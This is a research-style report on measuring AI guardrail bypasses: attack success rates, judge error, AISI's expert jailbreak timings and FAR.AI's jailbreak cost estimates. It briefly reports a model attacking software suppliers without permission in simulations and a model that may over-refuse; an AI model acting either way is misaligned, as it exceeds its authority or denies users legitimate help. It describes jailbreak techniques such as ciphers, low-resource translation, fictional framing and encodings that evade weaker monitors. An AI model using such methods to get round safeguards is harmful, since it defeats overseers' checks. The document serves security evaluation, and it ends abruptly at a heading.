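# Are AI guardrails being bypassed more often, and how do attack methods reach criminals?

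## What a guardrail bypass is and how its success is measured

Guardrails are the measures that keep an AI model from giving harmful help. Developers put them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, because a model that can write software can also write malware, and learning chemistry includes learning some dangerous chemistry. A bypass is any way of getting help that a guardrail is meant to block. It can be as simple as a lie, such as falsely claiming to have the owner's permission to break into a network. A jailbreak is a bypass that works through the wording or structure of what someone sends to the model.

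People have traded jailbreaks since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Researchers publish them, companies invite outsiders to report them, and criminals use some of the same methods. The many percentages used to judge whether bypassing is getting easier or harder measure three different things: how often attacks succeed in tests, how much effort a success takes, and how often real users get past a product's guardrails. A developer can improve on one of these without improving on the others.

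In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help it would otherwise refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hijacks the model by planting instructions in something it reads for the user, such as a web page or an email.

### The layers on a deployed model

A commercial model usually has several guardrails. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up.

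The innermost guardrail is refusal training. People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kinds of answers those people prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers also invent their own attacks and train the model to resist them. This training does not necessarily remove dangerous knowledge from the model.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read the main model's requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Stricter settings block more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a Claude model released that June, describes a "safety margin": the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including many that are probably innocent. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model,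 and more legitimate users had requests blocked. Access controls are a blunter tool that limits who can use a model. Anthropic built Fable 5 and a second product, Mythos 5, on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer guardrails and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

Other layers act on the user's account rather than the model's answer. When a customer's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the customer's access. In ChatGPT, OpenAI investigates signs of serious real-world harm in more depth and notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people.

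An attacker who gets past one layer may still be stopped by another. For example, a persuasive story may lead the model to answer, but a classifier may still block the answer. Monitoring can lead to an attacker losing the account, but when it works after the fact, it cannot take back what the model has already given. A disguise that fools one layer may well fool the next, so it is unsafe to assume that three layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss only one in a thousand. That would be true if they missed attacks independently of one another. A convincing lie is especially hard to handle, because a hired security tester and a burglar can send the same request. As Anthropic notes in its account of the Fable 5 classifiers, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization, and the text of the request may contain neither.

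An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, lacks most of these layers from the start. The maker cannot monitor how copies are used, ban their users or update the guardrails on them, and anyone who runs a copy can train it to stop refusing requests.

Bypasses also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks of its classifiers into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets help only within the safety margin, where that help is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a class of dangerous behaviours, so an attacker can reuse it across requests. A simple count of "successful jailbreaks" does not distinguish between these kinds.

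### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can be per attempt or per request. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The per-request rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked. Suppose a tester tries ten harmful requests ten times each and succeeds ten times in all. The per-attempt rate is 10%, but the per-request rate depends on how the successes are distributed. It is 100% if every request worked once, and 10% if all ten successes came from the same request.

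Published figures are mostly of the per-request kind. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the point that the name misleads, because the rate counts goals reached and not attacks that worked. The number of tries then becomes part of what the rate means. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

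If p is 1%, a single attempt fails 99% of the time. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 392 attempts, that probability rises to 98%, even though the guardrail is as strong on the last attempt as on the first.

The number 392 comes from a real case. In a 2023 comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, Huang and colleagues gave one attack a single final answer per request and scored it at 31%. The other attack got 392 answers per request, of which the best counted, and scored 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They also tried the dullest possible alternative, which was to send unchanged harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up high. At least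 one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, and many of the others were below 60%. (The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.)

For a trend, the per-attempt rate is informative when the attack, the requests and the judge all stay fixed. A fall then shows that newer models resist that attack better. It does not show much about attacks that nobody had invented when the test was written, and developers can train against anything public. The per-request rate is closer to what a stubborn attacker experiences, provided that every model in the series got the same number of tries. Bengio and colleagues plot one such series from developers' own figures, for models released between April 2024 and July 2025: success within ten attempts fell slightly over time and was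 still around one half. (They call these attacks "prompt injection", but use the term for any input designed to circumvent safeguards.)

### Why a hundred attempts are not a hundred coin tosses

The formula above is useful as a warning about repeated tries. As a forecast it is poor, because real attempts are not independent.

Requests differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance, in which case a hundred tries at each will unlock most of them. It could also mean that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, in which case repeated tries unlock nothing more than the first. Real sets of requests lie in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) starts from the finding that, when attackers repeat a jailbreak many times, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in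 the number of attempts. If all requests were equally hard, that quantity would eventually shrink by a constant factor with every extra attempt. Under a power law, it shrinks by a constant factor only each time the number of attempts doubles, so the most resistant requests take far more attempts to unlock than the simple formula predicts.

Attackers also adapt their prompts. In many automated attacks, a second model reads the refusal and rewrites the prompt, so each attempt depends on the one before. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that successes came early in the iterative attacks it ran. One of these attacks succeeded 477 times against Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at the first step. The number of new successes had dropped sharply by the third step, because the easy requests had already succeeded and further rewording did little for the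 hard ones.

Defenders can also react to repeated attempts. An account that sends a hundred high-risk requests may get a warning and then a ban, as in OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5. The attacker can open new accounts, but that takes some money and effort. A laboratory test that sends a hundred attempts straight to a model, with no account system, leaves out all of these effects.

### What counts as a success depends on the judge

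A person, or more often a program, has to decide whether an answer gave harmful help. How they decide affects the success rate more than most of the differences in success rates that people argue about.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier assigns a risk score. The third method uses a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, with written instructions to check whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. One class of attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. Across the 150 combinations of model and request,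 this class scored 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two methods and last under the third.

A good part of the gap comes from answers that neither refuse the request nor help with it. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. But the language-model judge, Qwen3, was more lenient than the classifier on an attack that wraps the request in science fiction, which scored 37.3% under Qwen3 and zero under the classifier. Nobody has checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting, and Nguyen and colleagues do not say which judge is correct.

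In their other experiment, they sent 50 unchanged requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each, at a common default setting for randomness. When asked once, the model had given no successful answer under any of the three judges. When asked 100 times, it gave at least one successful answer to 100% of the requests under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Incoherent text inflates the keyword figure, but even the lowest figure means that a single refusal from this old, small model was weak evidence that it would keep refusing.

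Repetition makes judge errors worse as well. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers will, over 50 independent tries, report a success for about 39.5% of requests on which the attack achieved nothing at all. Errors can also differ between models, and this matters more for trends. If α is the true success rate,

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α)

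Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and a judge classifies 80% of the results correctly on both. On the first model, the judge correctly labels 90% of successful attacks as successes but also mislabels 30% of failed attacks as successes, so it reports a 60% success rate. On the second, it labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so it reports 46%. Someone comparing an old model with a new one could mistake this 14-point difference for an improvement in safety. Newer models tend to write longer and different responses, so there is no reason to expect a judge's error rates to stay the same from one generation to the next.

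The choice of requests can also make a success rate misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests. Models had complied with these 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers found that only one of ten requests in the forbidden political activity category clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

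### One attack has many settings

Most attacks have settings that can be varied, such as which story to tell, how many rounds to allow and how heavily to encode the text. Papers tend to report the setting that worked best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, May 2026) argues that they should report all the settings tried, along with two other numbers. The first is the gap between the best setting's success rate and the average, calculated as (best − mean) / best. The second, union coverage, is the share of requests for which at least one setting got past the guardrail.

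An iterative rewriting attack on the open-weight model Mistral-7B succeeded on 69% of requests with the best of nine settings and 39.7% with the average setting, while 88% of requests succeeded with at least one setting. An attack that teaches the same model a cipher succeeded on 81% of requests with the best of 36 settings and about 16% on average, and every request succeeded with at least one setting. The cipher attack's headline rate, from its best setting, was therefore about five times the average but still understated what an attacker could achieve by trying every setting.

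Their case for publishing the whole spread is convincing, but union coverage across 36 settings counts 36 attempts per request, so part of the gain comes from repetition. The same problem spoiled the comparison of 31% with 89%. On a third model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, the cipher attack averaged 2.69% per setting. If the attempts had been independent and the requests equally hard, 36 tries would have unlocked about 62% of requests. The actual coverage was 43%. The attack failed on some requests in nearly every setting, which is the same uneven difficulty described above.

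Of the three choices, the success rate at the best setting alone is probably the least suitable for tracking a trend over years. A developer may block the one combination that a paper publicised, and that rate then drops sharply even though similar settings still work.

### Measuring effort

A success rate counts a jailbreak that worked on the first query the same as one that used every query allowed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes discounting each success by an amount that grows with the square of the number of extra steps, so an attack scores 100% only if every request succeeds on the first query. This helps compare automated attacks, but queries are cheap, and a shortage of skilled human labour is more likely to limit attacks on well-defended models.

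Researchers therefore also use two other measures. Expert time is the number of hours a red team, people who attack a system with permission, needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has reported it for successive models. The second measure is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which the research organisation FAR.AI has estimated. Both have an advantage over a fixed benchmark because experts look for whatever works now, so a developer gains little from having patched older attacks.

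The time and money experts need to find a jailbreak are imperfect measures of a guardrail's strength. Only a handful of experts test a handful of models, so one lucky find can change the result. The experts also learn between tests and acquire better tools, including AI. A longer time against a newer model is therefore fairly strong evidence of a stronger guardrail, because the testers had probably improved too. A shorter time could reflect either a weaker guardrail or better testers. Similarly, a lower cost may reflect cheaper computing rather than a weaker guardrail. Most importantly, both measures cover only the discovery of a jailbreak. Copying a finished one from a forum takes almost no time or money, and the ease of copying matters more for attackers with little skill than the difficulty of discovery.

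Anthropic has drafted a severity scale meant to account for this difference. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A method that is already public gets the highest score on the last criterion. The score for the same output can change over time. Finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021, would have been a severe result in the month it came to light, but scores zero today because every scanner detects it. A success rate would be the same in both years, so it would not show this change.

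### How often real users get through

No major developer appears to publish the rate at which real users bypass its guardrails. The nearest thing comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a model to grade sampled answers for content that OpenAI's rules disallow. These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers, for the "Thinking" version of each model:

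| Disallowed content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Help with wrongdoing became rarer, and hateful or extremist output became more common. These rates don't measure how often bypass attempts succeed, because they are shares of all sampled answers, nearly all of which went to people who wanted nothing harmful. A rate can therefore fall because fewer people asked for harmful output. The sample also excludes temporary chats, chats from users who opted out of sharing their data, and requests that other software sends through the model's programming interface, which a careful criminal would probably use. Rates often changed more during the life of one model than between a model and its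 successor.

OpenAI's data show that test results don't reliably predict how a model's failure rate will change in real use. The company tests its models on a set of difficult prompts drawn from past failures and publishes the results. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing on that set rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by at least half, the test rate moved in the same direction 7 times, about as often as expected by chance.

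Outsiders cannot do this work properly because they cannot see the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute by having newer models write fresh replies to public chats from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but too coarse to track the rate for violent wrongdoing, which changed by less than a factor of two from one model to the next.

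Account bans are the other public number. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025 and later reported 1.45 million for the second half. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. This sixteenfold increase in bans does not establish that misuse rose by the same amount. The 2025 page tied bans to the company's usage policy, while the 2026 page also lists its terms of service and its rules on unsupported regions, so a person may be banned for living in an unsupported region. Without a count of users, the rate of bans can't be calculated. Bans also depend on detection, so they increase when detection improves.

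A true bypass rate would divide the number of times users got help that the guardrails exist to block by the number of times they sought it. The unit counted, whether messages, conversations or people, would also have to be clear, because one user with a hundred failed attempts could otherwise outweigh ninety-nine others who succeeded on the first try. Companies can easily count the attempts they block, but many successful ones are missing from their statistics because whatever got them past the classifier also keeps them from being detected.

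Suppose 1,000 people try to bypass a guardrail and 50 succeed, but monitoring later catches only ten of the 50. The company knows about the 950 blocked attempts and ten of the bypasses, so it would report a success rate of about 1% when the true rate is 5%. If better monitoring then catches 25 of the 50, the reported rate rises to 2.6% although no guardrail has weakened. The company can avoid this problem by sampling conversations at random, regardless of how classifiers labelled them, and having someone judge what each user intended. But at GPT-5.4's rate, 100,000 randomly sampled answers would contain only about 16 that help with violent wrongdoing, and a user who lied convincingly about having permission would still look like an ordinary customer.

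## The UK AI Security Institute's tests, 2023 to 2026

Company statistics miss the bypasses that nobody at the company noticed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids this problem by having its own staff attack a model until they get through and record how long it took. The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it published its first results on guardrails in May 2024. The fullest public account is its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of work with more than 30 leading models.

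### How the testers work

The testers pose as attackers and ask a model for help that its developer's policies forbid. They are looking for a universal jailbreak rather than a single bad answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a conference talk about the team's work, AISI's Xander Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information out of a model.

Accuracy matters because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. When a jailbreak relies on heavy disguise, the model may comply with every request but get the chemistry wrong. AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks yield answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no guardrails. That is a much harder standard to meet than getting an answer without a refusal phrase.

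Developers give the testers a lot of help. For tests of its biological guardrails, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the monitoring models that decide what to block. OpenAI switched off some guardrail layers so that the testers could probe the others separately. When the testers find a jailbreak, they report it, the company tries to fix it, and the testers attack again.

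### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's best-known result compares the time needed to jailbreak two leading models for requests about biological misuse. The models, which AISI does not name, were released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the older model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well.

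A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That wording suggests a trend, but the comparison covers only two models. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* limits the claim to certain models and certain kinds of request. Biological misuse is one of the domains that companies defend most heavily, so the comparison shows guardrails close to their best. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, including the one that took seven hours.

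The ratio also compares two different tasks, since it took ten minutes to look up and apply a known attack and seven hours to invent a new one. Nobody knows how long the older model would have lasted if its developer had already fixed the publicly known weakness. It might have been half an hour or most of a day. Some of the 40-fold difference therefore comes from fixing known weaknesses, but the ratio doesn't show how much. Those fixes are still useful, because attackers who can't invent a jailbreak depend on known ones.

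For this comparison, AISI measured success by how often the model complied with requests it had been trained to refuse. It cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

Even so, the guardrails on some models clearly improved. AISI credits additional layers of protection, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and new training methods at OpenAI. Companies also put more work into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", but six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take the team seven hours to jailbreak.

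### Strong and weak guardrails on the same model

The type of request can matter almost as much as the choice of model. Davies says one model took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, about 30 times as long as the roughly 10 minutes it took for other harmful requests.

One reason is that companies build some of their classifiers for a single subject, so a classifier that looks for biological weapons won't catch fraud. Biology may also be easier to defend because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions, so a developer can block those questions without annoying many customers. In hacking, by contrast, people defending a network need much of the same help as people attacking it. Protection was uneven even within a single category, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

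This explains why public evidence on jailbreaks seems contradictory. A developer can publish strong test results for a new model while people on social media post its toxic answers within hours, and both can be accurate because the developer and the users tried different requests.

Davies says the time also differs between companies, at about 30 minutes for some developers' recent models and five hours for others. AISI found that basic jailbreaks anyone could look up worked on some very recent systems. It attributes the differences mainly to how much each company spends on building and testing its defences, and to which products get the strongest defences.

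The other large source of variation is how users access the model. AISI found much less progress on open-weight models, whose users can strip out the guardrails. Hosted models can have a milder version of this weakness, for example when a company lets customers retrain a model through its programming interface or offers an interface without some of the usual safeguards.

AISI notes that its results vary so widely that someone could show rapid progress or almost none, depending on which two models and category of request they picked. The variation also matters because criminals can choose which model to attack. The best-defended model protects against them only to the extent that the others are less useful, though AISI argues that strong guardrails on the most capable models can still give defenders more time.

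### Whether smarter models resist better

When Davies first worked on jailbreaks, some people expected the problem to shrink by itself, because smarter models would detect manipulation and refuse to help. AISI tested this with data from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan AI, where people attacked AI agents in many situations. It measured the average success rate of a selection of these attacks against each model and compared the results with the models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

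The relationship was weak, with a straight-line fit to GPQA score accounting for just under a tenth of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies describes the trend as positive, so more capable models tended to resist attacks somewhat better, but the effect was small compared with the 40-fold difference in expert time.

The weak correlation with capability does not establish AISI's conclusion that spending on defences makes the difference. If most of the models had similar GPQA scores, that alone would have weakened the correlation. The competition also measured how often a set of attacks succeeded, not how long an expert needs to find a new one. The model that took five hours on biology and 10 minutes on other subjects is better evidence for AISI's conclusion, because its general capability was the same in both tests and so cannot explain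 the gap.

In another example, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a less capable model with newer training resisted jailbreaks far better than a more capable model without it. GPT-6 Luna, the company's fastest and cheapest GPT-6 model, scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all the main tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help with biological and chemical weapons. Yet on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, Luna resisted 73.8% and Sol only 5.8%. OpenAI had introduced new training against jailbreaks between the two generations. Some of the gap is an artefact, because OpenAI had its attacking models write the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models. Luna may also score well because it refuses too much in general.

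A more capable main model can even make a guardrail less effective. If the main model understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not, an attacker can use it to hold a conversation that the monitor cannot follow.

### GPT-5.5 and the models after it

By spring 2026, AISI was also measuring how long it took to develop jailbreaks for cyberattacks. *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, an article in The Decoder, reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had specified, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the guardrails several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version held up because the version OpenAI had deployed had a configuration problem.

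The six-hour and seven-hour figures come from different domains and different tasks, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards got weaker. Six hours looks like a considerable improvement on the 10 minutes that Davies gives for requests outside biology, and it may mean that OpenAI had extended its heavier defences to hacking. This comparison is also loose, because Davies doesn't name the model or the requests.

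Models had meanwhile become much more capable, so an attacker who spent six hours on a jailbreak in 2026 got far more useful help than the same effort would have produced in 2023. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of the cyber tasks that AISI rates as apprentice-level. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network with no active defenders in two of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the same job would take a human expert about 20 hours.

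AISI tested the next OpenAI series, GPT-5.6, over several rounds. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round up to launch, often within hours. These jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

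OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks had more reassuring results. It used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, about 80 years on a single chip. With the blocking turned off, the best jailbreak let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, almost exactly its normal score. With the guardrails on, the model solved 10.0% using the same attack, and after further fixes it solved none. But that last result covers only one attack, which OpenAI had already found and fixed. AISI's testers, who could see the monitor's reasoning as they worked, kept finding others.

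AISI's run of successes has at least one apparent exception. According to Anthropic, no pre-launch tester of Fable 5, including AISI, had found a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026).

The evidence on jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, comes from OpenAI and four private red teams. The safeguards section of the model's system card describes no jailbreak test by AISI. The red teams looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model worse at the task, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and it added mitigations. AISI studied a different problem with Astra that month and found that, in simulations, the model attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

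Private testers' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak cannot simply be added to AISI's series of results, though these testers may be just as good as AISI's. The developer chose them and set the criteria, and OpenAI gives no number of hours to compare with the six for GPT-5.5.

AISI also depends on companies for access to models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Mythos 5.1 is the counterpart of Fable 5.1 for vetted users. AISI could still find weaknesses in a later test, but too late for Anthropic to change the guardrails before launch. If companies decide case by case which models AISI sees early, its timings may rise or fall because the mix of models has changed.

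### What a longer search means for safety

The testers were experts, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. Even a skilled outsider working alone and from scratch would probably need longer than AISI did, because the testers could often see which layer had blocked them and why, while an ordinary user sees only that the model has refused. An outsider who spends a day asking a commercial model about biological weapons also risks losing the account.

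Most attackers can build on other people's work. The older model in AISI's comparison took only 10 minutes to jailbreak because someone had already published a method. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. How long attackers can use a public jailbreak depends on how soon the developer notices and fixes the vulnerability.

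A day's work is also a small obstacle when a model has millions of users. If a thousand hobbyists each spent an hour trying to bypass its guardrails, they would put in more than 140 times the hours that AISI's expert needed. Most would be less skilled than the expert and many would try the same ideas, but only one person has to succeed and share the result.

Finding jailbreaks may not require many people either. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

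A longer search for a jailbreak still reduces some risks. It deters people who would give up after an evening and raises the chance that the searcher is banned. It also helps if the finder keeps the method private, as a careful criminal might, because everyone else then has to repeat the work. Davies expects attacks by determined adversaries to keep growing more complex and thinks defenders are a long way from solving the problem. The number of days a published jailbreak keeps working would be a more useful measure of the risk from people with little skill than the hours needed to find the first one.

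## FAR.AI's price of a jailbreak on strong and weak models

AISI's timings come from experts who had help from the companies. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, studied a cheaper attack that automatically combines public methods. In July 2026 it ran the same attacks against four leading commercial models and estimated the cost of jailbreaking each one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost at $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

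### How the search worked

The team broke known jailbreaks down into 67 reusable techniques. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, and the others disguise it, make the model more willing to answer, or follow up on its first reply. Most of the 67 came from published research, code repositories, forums and social media. The team usually rewrote them because it expected developers to have blocked exact copies of popular prompts.

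The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. All 1,500 attacks were static, meaning the attacker's text stayed the same whatever the model replied.

The attacks had 360 goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half are requests for technical details that have little legitimate use, and half are requests with an openly stated harmful purpose. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and ordinary knowledge overlap more.

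Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the team tested in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight goals in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team ran the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 goals. An attack that worked on at least three quarters of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The first round is cheap and loses few good attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight, while one that works on 20% has only about a 6% chance.

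A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the judge had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the jailbreak counts are more likely too low than too high. Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate.

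### How to calculate the price

FAR.AI calculated the $58 average by dividing the cost of testing the random attacks on Grok 4.5 by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total cost of about $3,700. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 18 universal jailbreaks, and the implied total is about $5,000.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. The average also treats ten variants of one idea as ten discoveries, which makes a model look easier to break than it is. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate. They imagined an attacker who takes attacks from the pool in random order, tries each on eight requests, drops the ones that work on fewer than half, and tests the rest thoroughly until one passes. The attacker's expected cost is

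cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that an attack passes the eight-request screen. N is the number of attacks in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the thorough test. R corrects for near-duplicates, equalling 1 when the successful attacks share no techniques and growing as they overlap. The thorough test uses 103 attempts, the number needed to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with conventional error rates.

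Suppose the pool has 1,000 attacks, each attempt costs two cents, and a tenth of the attacks pass the screen. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts per attack, which costs 35 cents. If 20 of the 1,000 attacks would pass both tests, the attacker tries about 50 attacks to find one, at a cost of $17.50. If the successful attacks overlap enough to make R equal to 1.5, the expected cost rises to about $26.

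With FAR.AI's data, the formula gives these costs:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Hacking | $206 | $581 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

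The screen saves a lot of money. An attacker who skips it and tests every attack thoroughly would pay $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Timm and colleagues varied the other settings, the dollar amounts changed, but Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in hacking alone, which appears to be another simple average. The announcement calls hacking Grok's weakest domain, but under the fuller formula, hacking is the most expensive of the four domains in which the search found anything. That could happen if many of the hacking jailbreaks were near-duplicates or barely reached the 75% threshold.

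The announcement also wrongly describes the $58 as the price of an attack that works in every domain tested. A jailbreak had to be universal in at least one domain to count, and most of those the random search found were universal in only one. None was universal in biology on any model.

### What the $14,000 figure means

When a search finds nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace W with 3 in these cases, using a statistical rule of thumb. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks work, so an attacker would have to try more than 300 on average to find one that does.

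The $14,200 is therefore a lower limit on the average cost of this kind of search. It is the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, so it can't be used to compare how hard Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are to break. An attacker could pay less with luck, and far less with a better method. FAR.AI's attacks also found nothing on GPT-5.5, which AISI's testers broke in six hours, or $3,000 of labour even at $500 an hour. AISI's testers also got through the GPT-5.6 series' guardrails before launch.

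FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which explains part of the difference. These attacks work better against well-defended models but are too expensive to run across thousands of combinations. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said they deliberately didn't make the test as hard as possible.

The low prices also depend on the attacker already having FAR.AI's software, which took a team of specialists to build, and they leave out the attacker's time. FAR.AI presents the prices as a measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, and does not claim that anyone would pay them. For an attacker without the software, the ranking of the models is more informative than the dollar amounts.

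### Strong and weak defences

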